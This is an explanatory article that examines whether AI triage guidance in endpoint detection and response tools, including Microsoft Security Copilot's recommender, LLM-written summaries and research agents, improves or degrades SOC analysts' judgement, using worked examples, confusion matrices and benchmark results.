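# AI guidance in endpoint detection and response: does it improve or degrade analysts' judgement?

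## Endpoint alerts and the judgement an analyst has to make

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software for an organisation's endpoints, meaning its laptops, desktops and servers. It records activity on each machine, raises an alert when activity resembles an attack, and lets a security analyst act on the machine remotely, for instance by disconnecting it from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum on how US federal agencies should adopt EDR, defines it as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. Extended detection and response (XDR) applies the same approach to email, identity, cloud and network data.

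Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems. First-tier analysts triage the alerts, deciding whether to close each one or investigate further. A second tier investigates what the first passes on, and a third does forensics and hunts for attackers on its own initiative. In the 2026 SOC survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts among the most frequent triggers for a response, according to ITWeb's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations*.

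Many EDR tools now add AI guidance to alerts, such as a summary, a proposed verdict, or a list of things to check or do. Understanding how analysts judge alerts without this guidance makes it easier to see what the guidance could improve or degrade.

### From telemetry to incident

Endpoint alerts are based on telemetry, a record of processes started, files written, connections made and accounts used. A process is a running program, and its record normally includes its parent (the program that started it) and the command that launched it. Nearly all of the recorded activity is ordinary work. A detection rule is a standing search through the telemetry for a pattern that attackers tend to produce.

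*Suspicious MS Office Child Process*, from the search and security software company Elastic, is a real rule of this kind. It matches when one of eight Office-related programs, including Word, Excel and Outlook, starts any of several dozen listed system tools on a Windows machine. One of those tools is PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows. Word has little need to start PowerShell when someone is writing a letter, but malicious documents often make it do so. The rule has one built-in exception, for a call that Outlook makes to the Windows search settings. Elastic rates every match as medium severity, whether the document is malicious or legitimate.

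An alert means that a record matched a pattern. This rule does not check who sent the document or who runs the server that the script contacts, so the analyst has to find out.

The tool also groups alerts that seem related into an incident. Microsoft lists some of the criteria that its own product, Defender XDR, uses: shared users and devices, shared files and processes, closeness in time, and sequences of events that point to a multistage attack. The full list is proprietary. Defender does not merge a closed incident with another one, even when its correlation logic indicates that they belong together. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may therefore see the same attacker's next alert without the first one beside it.

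### One alert, worked by hand

In an invented example, a clerk in accounts opens a Word document named as an invoice. Word starts PowerShell with a long encoded command, and PowerShell connects to a server that no machine in the company has contacted before. This triggers a detection rule, which adds a medium-severity alert to the queue.

Under Elastic's investigation guide for the rule, the analyst first checks which process started which, whether each program is in its expected location on the disk, and whether it has a valid digital signature. Here the chain of processes is short, and the most informative evidence is the encoded command, which takes a minute to decode. A command that downloads and runs a program would be strong evidence of an attack, while one that fetches a price list from a supplier would be evidence against it.

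The analyst next checks for other alerts on the same user or machine over the past 48 hours. A warning about a suspicious email to the clerk an hour earlier would make the current alert more suspicious. Then the analyst retrieves the document, usually from the downloads folder or the mailbox, and opens it in a sandbox, an isolated machine, to see whether it contacts outside addresses, changes system settings or schedules a task to run later. The analyst also computes the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, and looks it up in public databases of known malware. A match is strong evidence that the file is malicious, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the databases won't yet list a file made last night.

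The analyst still needs context, which often lies outside the EDR tool, such as who runs the server, whether the accounts department uses a macro (a small program inside a document) that behaves like this, and whether anyone scheduled a security test this week. The analyst may find the answers within minutes by checking the asset database or change records or by phoning the clerk, or may find that nobody knows.

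An analyst can call the alert malicious after establishing that the decoded command fetched a program and that the program ran. A benign verdict needs more evidence, because finding no harm does not explain the activity. The analyst would want to know what the macro is, who wrote it and why it contacts that server. According to Elastic's guide, the activity "is unlikely to happen legitimately". If the verdict is malicious, the guide's next steps are to isolate the machine, reset the exposed passwords and search for other victims.

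*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe on six past cases from their own systems. They had 30 minutes and could use their usual tools, but not AI. The analysts classified 60 of 72 cases correctly, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. Two of the six cases were real threats, one a machine contacting a command-and-control server (a server from which an attacker directs infected machines) and the other a malicious PowerShell script. Of the 24 answers on these two cases, 19 were right, four were wrong and one was blank.

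The three best performers compared several log fields, checked them against the asset database and searched for related activity. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes without looking at the addresses or domains in the alerts, and was very sure of the answers. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. Finding and assembling the evidence was the hard part, and a good summary might help with that. But the study is small, and the security tools had already blocked both threats, so it shows little about how these analysts would handle an attack in progress.

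### What the labels mean

A true positive is an alert that correctly identifies a real attack. A false positive is an alert that is factually wrong. Barracuda, a security vendor, uses the term only for alerts about activity that did not occur or was misinterpreted. A benign positive is an alert that correctly describes harmless activity. If the clerk's macro turns out to be a genuine finance tool, the rule worked as designed and the alert is a benign positive. Microsoft classifies these alerts as "informational, expected activity" and advises analysts to keep expecting them, because a real attacker may later trigger the same one.

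Sources apply these terms differently. Moosmann and colleagues class a scheduled vulnerability scan as a false positive, while Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* class authorised suspicious activity, such as a penetration test, as a benign true positive. The study lists another of the six cases as a false positive, but a footnote says that the machine should never have produced that traffic and calls the alert a true alarm. These inconsistencies make published false positive rates hard to compare. For counting missed attacks, it is safer to divide alerts only into malicious and benign, with false positives and benign true positives both treated as benign.

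### A thousand alerts

Recall and precision describe how an aid performs on that split. Recall is the share of real attacks that it labels malicious, and precision is the share of its malicious verdicts that are right. The base rate is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which doesn't depend on the aid.

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 are real attacks, a base rate of 1%. The aid has 90% recall and wrongly labels 10% of harmless alerts as malicious.

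| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Among 1,000 alerts that include ten attacks, the aid misses one attack and labels 99 harmless alerts malicious. Its precision is 9 out of 108, about 8%, so an analyst who opens the alerts it labels malicious will find eleven harmless ones for every attack. Its benign verdicts are right 891 times in 892. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable either verdict is. The aid is right on 900 alerts, while a useless aid that labelled everything benign would be right on 990 and miss all ten attacks.

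In general, precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)), where the false alarm rate is the 10% above. When the base rate is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to the security researcher Stefan Axelsson, who called neglecting it the base-rate fallacy. The paper also cites a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, roughly one in 1,100 of the same aid's malicious verdicts would be right.

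Base rates vary greatly depending on which alerts are counted. Intezer (2026), a vendor that sells AI triage and so has an interest in the answer, reports that almost 9% of the endpoint alerts that the endpoint tool had not dealt with automatically were malicious. At that base rate, the same aid would have a precision of about 47%. Readers therefore can learn little from a precision figure about how the aid would perform elsewhere unless they also know the base rate.

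### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. Psychologists studying pilots and cockpit aids in the 1990s distinguished two errors it causes. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not report it. For example, the AI summary of the clerk's alert might cover Word and PowerShell but leave out a scheduled task that the script created two minutes later, so an analyst who relies on the summary never finds the task. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when the analyst isolates the laptop because the AI labelled the activity malicious, although the log on the same screen shows a known finance macro.

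When the AI wrongly labels a real attack benign and the analyst accepts that verdict and closes the alert, researchers could reasonably classify the error as commission or omission. The analyst has acted on bad advice, which is commission, but has also done nothing further about the attack, which looks like omission. Since this is the error that lets an intruder stay, it makes more sense to count missed intrusions directly than to argue over the category.

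Following an aid can reduce or increase missed attacks, depending on the aid's recall. Imagine a team that finds eight attacks in ten unaided, roughly the rate in the Moosmann study. If its analysts adopted every verdict of the aid in the table, they would miss one attack in ten instead of two. With an aid of 60% recall, they would miss four. Analysts who check the aid's verdicts can in principle miss fewer attacks than in either case by catching its mistakes, but with the aid in the table they would have to find one wrong benign verdict among 892.

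### Where an intrusion gets missed

A missed intrusion is a real attack that the tool never flagged, that nobody looked at, or that a person or automated system closed as harmless. An intrusion can be missed at four points.

1. **No alert.** The endpoint may have no EDR software, or no rule may match. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, described an intrusion of 2024 at a federal agency in which the attackers passed through a web server that had no endpoint protection at all. In another case, a test attack on a client organisation, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) found that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection at the network layer. Guidance on alerts cannot help here, because there is no alert to give guidance on.

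2. **An alert that nobody opens.** At the same federal agency the intruders got in on 11 July. On 15 July the EDR tool detected one of their programs, which relayed traffic to a server they controlled, and nobody at the agency saw the alert. The intruders broke into a second server on 24 July, and the SOC caught on only when further alerts came on 31 July. Severity ratings can have the same effect as inattention. Cybersecurity Dive reports on two CISA test attacks, published in August 2026. In one organisation, analysts swamped by false alarms did not act on alerts rated low and medium. In the other, a water utility, three malicious files each set off a medium-severity alert, and staff isolated the machines after about 10, two and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The clerk's alert would carry the same medium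 rating.

3. **An alert that the tool closes.** Microsoft notes that Defender resolves some alerts automatically, and customers can also write suppression rules that keep chosen alerts out of the queue. A tool can also report a threat as dealt with when it is not. Intezer found an active compromise behind 1.6% of the alerts it followed up with a live forensic scan, although the endpoint tool had marked the threat as mitigated. One analyst in the Moosmann study justified a verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK", which is a risky inference if such marks are sometimes wrong.

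4. **An alert that an analyst closes.** In the first of the two organisations from the August 2026 tests, the SOC closed an alert that CISA's attackers had set off as a false positive. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* gives the reason: nobody there could work out who owned the affected server.

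## How the tools produce summaries, verdicts and next steps

Three kinds of system produce AI guidance on alerts, and they miss different things because they work from different evidence. A recommender compares a new alert with past ones and proposes the verdict or action that analysts chose for similar ones. A language model summarizes the records in an incident. An agent runs its own searches before giving a verdict.

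Microsoft's Security Copilot, the AI assistant in Defender XDR, produces summaries, verdicts and next steps. It competes with CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI, SentinelOne's Purple AI and the AI features of Google Security Operations. Freitas and Gharib (2024) reviewed the field in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* and found little public information on how other vendors' automated triage worked or how well it performed. Their paper, written at Microsoft, describes Copilot's recommender in enough detail to follow an alert through it.

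### The recommender

Guided Response is the part of Copilot that proposes verdicts and actions. Microsoft launched it in April 2024, and it was the only one of Copilot's five original skills that did not use a language model. It learns from the grades that customers' analysts give to incidents (true positive, false positive or benign positive). Microsoft retrains it every week and runs it on new alerts every 15 minutes, with a separate copy for each region.

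The pipeline turns each alert into one row of a table. Five columns record categories: the customer organisation, the detection rule, the product that raised the alert, the type of activity and the severity. Another 67 columns hold numbers that Microsoft designed with its security researchers and that the paper does not list. Because the model needs numbers rather than names, the pipeline gives every rule and every organisation its own column, with a 1 if the alert belongs to it and a 0 if not. Some regions have more than 100,000 rules, so the pipeline first groups those with fewer than ten alerts. If a team's rule for a new threat has fired only four times, the model can't distinguish it from any other rare rule.

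Next, the pipeline adds up the rows of all alerts in the same incident. If two of the alerts came from one rule, that rule's column holds a 2. The sum preserves how often each rule fired but loses the order, unless one of the 67 numbers records it. A strange login followed by a new program on a server could therefore look the same as the reverse. If analysts gave conflicting grades within an incident, the pipeline uses the majority grade and treats a tie as a true positive.

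By this point the table has tens of thousands of columns, too many for the computers that train the model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, replaces them with about 40. Each new column, or component, is a weighted sum of the old ones:

component = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the old columns and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The method picks the weights so that the first component captures as much of the variation between incidents as one number can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Forty components keep 95% of the variation. However, the method does not use the grades. A column that is almost always zero adds very little variation, so the discarded 5% may include a rare feature that would have separated an attack from ordinary work.

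The model that assigns the grade is a random forest, a collection of 100 to 400 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether component 7 is above 0.3, that ends in a grade. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past incidents, so the trees make different mistakes. The model's confidence is the degree to which the trees agree.

Copilot shows a triage recommendation only if the model's confidence passes a cutoff, which Microsoft sets so that 90% of the recommendations shown are right. Microsoft reports that 41% of incidents get a recommendation at that cutoff. Of 1,000 incidents, 590 would get no recommendation, and about 41 of the other 410 would get a wrong one. A missing recommendation means only that the model's confidence was too low, but an analyst might take it as a sign that the incident is harmless.

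In this calculation, a recommendation is "right" if it matches the grade a customer's analyst gave. The model predicts what analysts would call the incident, which is a good guide to whether an attack took place only if their grades were accurate. If a team routinely closes one rule's alerts as benign without looking, the model can learn that habit, because its data include a column for the organisation and another for the rule. The test will then count the model's prediction as correct. Freitas and Gharib want the model to learn each team's tendencies, with good reason, because some habits reflect real knowledge of the organisation's software, but you can't tell from the grades alone which habits do.

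#### Similar incidents and recommended actions

Guided Response also lists up to five similar incidents from the same organisation's past 180 days. It looks first for incidents in which exactly the same set of rules fired and which have the same triage recommendation. If it finds fewer than five, it adds incidents with the same rules but a different recommendation. If there are still too few, it compares the compressed rows by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions:

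similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, the maximum, because one is twice the other. The lists (3, 4) and (8, 0) score 0.6, below the 0.9 that Microsoft requires. Two incidents can therefore count as nearly identical even if one has twice as many alerts of each kind.

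Security experts at Microsoft checked the precedents suggested for 1,000 incidents and judged 94% of them relevant. But these precedents aren't an independent check on a verdict, because the search puts incidents with the same recommendation first. An analyst who opens the list to check a benign verdict will tend to find earlier benign verdicts, even if the same rules have also caught real attacks.

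A second random forest chooses one of three responses to an individual alert: contain the user's account, isolate the device, or stop a virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software). Hand-written rules then identify the account or machine to act on. Microsoft trained this forest only on alerts where customers had taken an action, so it predicts which action analysts would prefer once they had decided to act. Its training data included no examples of analysts looking at an alert and rightly doing nothing, although Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts take no action on most alerts.

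#### The clerk's alert in the recommender

Suppose the clerk's invoice is malicious. The encoded command downloads a program, which creates a scheduled task two minutes later without triggering any rule. Suppose also that the finance department has a legitimate macro that has triggered the same rule as the invoice thirty times in the past six months, and that analysts graded all thirty alerts as benign positives.

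The new alert has the same organisation, rule, product, type and severity as the old ones, so it can differ from them only in the 67 numbers. If none of those reflects what the command does, the forest will recommend a benign verdict with high confidence. The analyst would see a card proposing to classify the incident as informational, along with five past incidents, all involving the finance macro. The action model might still recommend isolating the laptop, since nothing in the published pipeline keeps the two models' recommendations consistent. Such a contradiction would be a good reason for the analyst to decode the command.

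Since the 2024 paper, Microsoft has added recommendations to Guided Response based on live threat intelligence, which is information about servers and tools that attackers are currently using. If that intelligence already included the server that PowerShell contacted, the clerk's incident might get a warning that would not be available from the thirty benign precedents. Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains that organisations can also upload their own procedures so that the recommendations follow local policy. For example, a procedure requiring staff to check every finance macro against a list of approved ones would address the error in the clerk's incident, provided that somebody keeps the list up to date.

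### The written summary

Copilot writes a summary when an analyst opens an incident. According to Microsoft, the summary can include when and where the attack started, a timeline, the machines and accounts involved, the names of any known attackers, and indicators of compromise (traces, such as file hashes, that the analyst can search for elsewhere). A summary can cover up to 100 alerts, according to Microsoft's training material.

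A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word from the text before it. To produce a summary, the software retrieves records about the incident and puts them in the model's prompt with instructions. The model then generates the text, and further software processes it before it appears on the screen. The model's training may have included a great deal about attacks in general, but its only information about this incident is what the software put in the prompt.

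*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, by Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), describes a research prototype that uses instructions of this kind. Its summary prompt asks for an executive summary, indicators of compromise and a confidence score, and includes the rule "Never invent data." Such a rule makes invention less likely but can't prevent it, so it matters that Copilot's summary links the evidence it mentions to the pages for the file or address.

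For the clerk's alert, an invented but typical summary might read:

> At 10:14, Word on a laptop in the accounts department opened an invoice and started PowerShell with an encoded command. PowerShell then connected to an external server not previously seen in the organisation. This activity is consistent with a malicious document. One device and one user are affected.

Everything in the summary is accurate, and it saves the analyst a few minutes of piecing records together, but it omits the scheduled task. The task triggered no alert, so it may exist only in the raw telemetry and never have reached the prompt. The summary also mentions the encoded command without decoding it. Copilot has a separate script analyser for that, another of its five original skills, but the analyst has to think of using it. The thirty earlier alerts from the finance macro are missing too. A reader who knew of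 them would notice that the evidence in the summary fits the genuine macro just as well.

The summary also doesn't show whether a search found nothing or never happened. "One device and one user are affected" could mean that the software looked for the same file on every machine in the company and found it on only one, or that the incident contains one alert. An analyst deciding whether to look for other victims needs to know which.

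Some omissions are inevitable when 100 alerts become a few paragraphs. A more avoidable problem is that Microsoft's list of what the summary contains assumes there was an attack. The list includes the start of the attack, for example, even though harmless activity has none. This wording could plausibly make analysts more suspicious of benign alerts, which would take more time but lead them to miss fewer intrusions. Microsoft describes the summary as a faster starting point that doesn't replace the analyst's judgement.

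### The agent

An agent can collect the evidence that a summary lacks. Eilertsen and colleagues, of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built a simple agent and published its prompts. They tested it on two half-hour stretches of web server logs. During one, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and broke in, while the other was quiet. The researchers made up an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour".

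1. A fixed query produces an overview of the network logs, with the number of events and alerts and the most frequent warnings and addresses.
2. A language model receives the alert and the overview and returns a plan. The plan can include up to four ready-made queries and one that the model writes itself, and it must include a keyword search of the server's text logs.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan. It blocks any query that could change data, and it limits each query to five rows of results.
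4. A second call to the same model turns the results into a summary with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. A third call receives the summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or else asks for more evidence. In that case the process goes back to step 2, but only once.

The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each half-hour with each of four small language models. For comparison, they also had the models give a verdict from the alert and overview alone. No model classified the attack as malicious in any run without the searches, but each did so in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs with them. The verdict instructions were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the earlier steps, which found evidence of the attack in the logs and gave it to the model.

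The test was easy. All the runs on malicious data used the same attack, so they show how consistent the models are but reveal little about how the models would perform on other attacks. The prompt for the planning step also listed repeated login failures among the behaviours to look for, which nearly gave the models the answer. The logs came from a server and its network traffic, and lacked the process records that an EDR tool would provide. Eilertsen and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, which seems right.

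The models had more trouble with the quiet half-hour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini asked for a second round of searches in 98 of 100 runs and still answered "uncertain" every time. Human analysts also find it hard to reach a benign verdict, and searching the same logs again may not help. The researchers prefer an uncertain verdict to a wrong one, but if a tool returned "uncertain" for every harmless alert, the analyst would still have to review the whole queue.

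#### What gets lost between the steps

The third call never receives the search results themselves, so the verdict can't take into account anything the summary leaves out. For example, the paper's sample summary reports 286 failed logins from 127.0.0.1 and lists that address as an indicator of compromise. But every computer uses 127.0.0.1 as its own address, so the attempts must have reached the login service from something on the server, perhaps a web application that passed them on. An experienced analyst would want to identify that source and would know that searching other machines for 127.0.0.1 is pointless.

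The sample summary also gives a confidence of 0.5 that someone was scanning the server. The sample verdict gives 0.7, with the same justification word for word. If both samples come from the same run, the confidence went up without any new evidence.

That is possible because the model writes these scores as text, like the rest of its output. Guided Response's 90% comes from comparing recommendations with grades that analysts had already given, whatever the quality of those grades. Nobody checked the agent's 0.9 in this way. An analyst who sees a confidence of 90% on the screen should want to know whether it comes from such a comparison or the model just wrote it.

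#### The clerk's alert in the agent

With access to endpoint telemetry, an agent of this kind could list the processes that Word started, decode the command, look up the downloaded program and search for changes to the laptop. It could find the scheduled task, because it isn't limited to activity that triggered an alert. The analyst might then see a report along these lines:

> Verdict: malicious. The encoded command downloaded a program from an external server and ran it. Two minutes later the program created a scheduled task that restarts it every hour. Recommended next steps: isolate the laptop, reset the user's password and search for the same file on other devices.

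This is much more useful than the summary, and an analyst can check each claim against the telemetry. Whether the agent can produce it depends on its searches. Eilertsen and colleagues gave their agent logs from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it, and the agent could not extend that period. It would include the scheduled task but not a suspicious email that reached the clerk an hour earlier. Elastic's guide tells human analysts to look back 48 hours. The five-row limit could also hide the task if the laptop had recorded many other changes at the time.

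Some of the evidence isn't in the logs. For example, an analyst can't find out from a query whether the clerk was expecting an invoice from this supplier unless somebody wrote it down.

### What analysts have on their screens in late 2026

In Defender, the summary and recommendations appear in a panel beside the incident. Microsoft sorts the recommendations into cards for triage, containment, investigation and remediation. A card shows the account or machine concerned, the reason for the recommendation, and a button that carries out the action. For questions that only the user can answer, such as whether the clerk was expecting the invoice, Copilot drafts a message that the analyst can send through Teams, Microsoft's chat program.

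Many organisations now have these features without choosing them separately. Microsoft (2026) announced in March that Security Copilot was included in its E5 and E7 business licences at no additional cost.

Microsoft has also introduced agents that start without waiting for an analyst. Its Security Alert Triage Agent runs as soon as a supported alert arrives. According to Microsoft, the agent assigns the alert to itself, gives a verdict with a written explanation and a diagram of its steps, then resolves the alert if it's a false alarm or leaves the incident open if the verdict is malicious. In May 2026 the agent supported emails reported by users and, in preview, certain cloud and identity alerts, but not endpoint alerts like the clerk's. Its verdict appears in the section of the panel labelled "Guided Response Triage", so an analyst can't tell from the label whether a language model or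 a random forest produced a verdict.

For email alerts, analysts can correct the agent in plain language. In Microsoft's example, an analyst explains that emails from a certain address come from the company's training provider and aren't phishing unless the link leads to malware. The agent stores the correction and applies it to later alerts. This teaches the system about an organisation faster than waiting for hundreds of grades to accumulate, but a mistaken correction will also affect every similar alert that follows. Administrators can decide who can make corrections, and can edit or delete them.

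*Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, introduced a Security Analyst Agent for deeper investigations. The agent can work through about 100 megabytes of data and present its findings with supporting evidence. The post also announced a chat feature in Defender that lets analysts ask follow-up questions about an incident. In the clerk's case, an analyst who had read the summary could find the scheduled task by asking what else changed on the laptop in the next ten minutes, but would first have to suspect that there was something to find.

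In November 2026, Microsoft made Microsoft Perception, a larger set of agents, generally available (Microsoft, 2026). Its Triage Agent gives verdicts on alerts. Its Attack Investigation Agent then examines the confirmed threats across endpoints, email, accounts and cloud systems, including activity that triggered no alert. The investigation agent also reconstructs a timeline and recommends responses in order of priority. Security teams must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026).

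This order can cause intrusions to be missed. If the quicker Triage Agent wrongly classifies the clerk's alert as benign, the more thorough Attack Investigation Agent, the one that could find the scheduled task, may never examine the laptop.

Microsoft claims that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. This figure counts the alerts on which the agent reaches a verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

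Microsoft has given another of its figures two meanings, applying it both to people who use its phishing agent and to the agent itself. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that security professionals who used the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails, and attributed the result to independent randomised studies. The Defender blog post from the same month claims that the agent itself identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone. Neither claim concerns endpoint alerts.

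## How often the guidance is wrong, and in which direction

Microsoft's figures for its newer agents don't show how many attacks the agents label harmless. For Guided Response, the older recommender, readers can work this out from a confusion matrix in Freitas and Gharib's paper. This table compares the model's verdicts with the grades given by customers' analysts, which count as the correct answers. It covers 9,160 incidents from one of Microsoft's regions.

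| Analyst's grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |
| Total | 1,057 | 5,139 | 2,964 | 9,160 |

The model gave one of the two harmless grades to 220 of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had graded as true positives, so it missed 19% of the attacks. Freitas and Gharib call this error "rare (2.4%)", but 2.4% is the share of all 9,160 incidents. Seven in eight of those were harmless, so the model had no attack to miss in them.

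The model erred far less often in the other direction, calling 128 of the 8,011 harmless incidents true positives, or 1.6%. When it called an incident a true positive, it was right 88% of the time. An analyst who rechecked every incident it graded harmless would find about one attack in every 37. The model's recall of 81% is close to the 79% that analysts in the Moosmann study reached on real threats without AI, but the cases differed so much that the comparison is only rough.

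The 19% may be too high. Freitas and Gharib report that 81% of all the model's errors involve the benign positive grade, which security teams define in different ways. One team might grade an authorised penetration test as a true positive and another as a benign positive. If the model disagrees with a team's grade for such a test, it hasn't missed an attack. But differing definitions can't explain the 50 true positives that the model called false positives. Even if the other 170 misgraded true positives were all disputes about definitions, the model would still have missed 50 of the remaining 979 attacks, about 5%.

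However, this was Guided Response's best region of the twelve for which Freitas and Gharib report results. It scored 0.91 on a measure that combines precision and recall and averages them over the three grades, against an average of 0.87, and no other region scored above 0.88. Freitas and Gharib don't break down the errors in the other regions by direction.

For all of these results, Microsoft ran the model offline on past incidents and counted every grade it produced. The live system has a 90% cutoff, so it shows a triage recommendation for only about 41% of incidents. The cutoff should remove many of the model's worst guesses, but it applies to precision, and a model can meet it while missing many attacks. In the table, 92% of the benign positive grades and 97% of the false positive grades were right without any cutoff, so if Microsoft applied the requirement to each grade separately, all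 220 errors could have reached an analyst's screen.

The cutoff hides 59% of incidents, so the live queue must be harder than the test. Freitas and Gharib say this is partly because analysts don't grade every type of incident, so the training data don't represent everything that arrives. They publish no confusion matrix for the recommendations that customers see, so readers can't tell what share of live attacks gets a recommendation of "harmless".

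A wrong recommendation will usually stay wrong. Guided Response can revise its grade when new alerts join an incident, but does so for only 2% of incidents, mostly because the typical incident is short and contains few alerts.

### Attacks that analysts closed by mistake

More seriously, the confusion matrix is built as if the analysts were always right. If an analyst closed a real attack as harmless, that attack is in one of the table's two lower rows, where a harmless grade from the model counts as a success.

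A small number of these mistakes could change the result a lot. Suppose that 2% of the 8,011 incidents graded harmless were real attacks, and that the model also graded them all harmless. The model would then have missed 160 more attacks, for a total of 380 out of 1,309, or 29%. The 2% is invented, but analysts do make such mistakes. In the Moosmann study, analysts got four of 24 answers on real threats wrong and left another blank.

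The same grades train the model, so it can also repeat analysts' mistakes. For example, a new kind of attack might hit an organisation four times in a month, and analysts who haven't seen it before might close three of the four incidents as benign. At the next weekly training, the model would receive three examples graded harmless and one graded malicious. If the attack came a fifth time, the model might well recommend a benign verdict, and an analyst who accepted it would add a fourth harmless grade to the training data. The model's confidence could rise each time this happened, without any new evidence about the attack.

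The loop breaks if somebody discovers the intrusion and corrects the old grades. This is most likely for attacks with visible effects, such as ransomware. The wrong grades stay in place when an intruder quietly copies files for a year.

Customer feedback has the same weakness. Freitas and Gharib report that 89% of customers' responses to recommendations were positive, based on whether customers confirmed or dismissed them. An analyst who confirms a wrong benign verdict therefore adds to the 89%. Researchers outside Microsoft can't easily avoid this problem. Microsoft has published GUIDE, a dataset of a million graded incidents from the region in the table, which anyone can use to train and test a rival model. But customers assigned those grades too, and Freitas and Gharib describe them as ground truth.

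Experts could audit the guidance by regrading a random sample of closed incidents without seeing the original grade or the model's recommendation. Microsoft's experts checked the suggested precedents, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the triage grades.

### Errors in written summaries

The best figures on written summaries come from a study at Google, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), which involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Language models wrote the summaries that close investigations and go to managers, auditors and lawyers. When the models worked alone, 35% of the summaries left out critical details and 42% contained factual errors.

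Some summaries had both faults, so adding the two figures would count those summaries twice. Between 42% and 77% of the summaries had at least one fault. At best, a stakeholder had a 58% chance of receiving a complete and correct summary.

The models in this study summarised incidents that people had already investigated. An EDR tool summarises an incident before anyone has established what happened, which seems harder, but the analyst can check the summary against the underlying records when opening the incident. A lawyer with a closing report probably can't. The study's models are also older than those in current products. The study therefore shows that these faults were common, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how often any current tool makes them.

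Kramer and colleagues also tried having the model help an analyst write the summary. This took analysts less effort than writing one themselves, and the summaries were more readable and consistent. *DeepFaith* (2026), which proposes tying each incident report more closely to recorded evidence, cites the study as showing that results are more reliable when a person takes part. This makes sense when the analyst has done the investigation and will notice a wrong address or a missing machine. But greater readability could also reduce accuracy, because a false statement is easy to miss in a well-written paragraph.

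An analyst can check a false statement against the log, but has nothing to check when the guidance omits something. Omissions also tend to make an incident look smaller than it is, since leaving out a second infected machine or a stolen password removes a reason for concern. Leaving out an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled security test, would instead make harmless activity look worse. Kramer and colleagues' headline figures don't separate these cases.

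Long logs make omissions more likely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark of language models on security incidents, notes that logs are so repetitive that analysts and models alike struggle to pick out the key details. To deal with this, the system in the paper has the model summarise the first part of the material, then read each later part together with the summary so far. This keeps each prompt short, but the model has to select details before it has read everything. A login at 09:50 may look routine in the first part and be left out of the summary. If the fifth part shows that the same account disabled a security tool at 11:00, the model no longer has the login in front of it.

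### Benchmarks of AI investigation

For agents that run their own searches, the evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks, all modelled on real ones, in the systems of a fictional company that Microsoft uses for product demonstrations. The logs fill 57 tables. An agent receives an alert and some related details, and must answer a question about a later stage of the attack, such as which account the intruder used next. It has 25 steps to search the tables, without being told their layout.

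An agent scores 1 for the right answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit if it contains findings from earlier on the path. The finding one step before the answer adds 0.4, the one two steps before adds 0.4² (0.16), and the one three steps before adds 0.4³ (0.064). An average score of 0.6 therefore means that the agent answered at most 60% of the questions correctly, and probably fewer.

The highest published scores are 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.582 for GPT-5.1, both 2025 models. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293, so scores doubled within a few model generations. The best models of late 2026 would probably score considerably higher than 0.606, but the published results don't include them.

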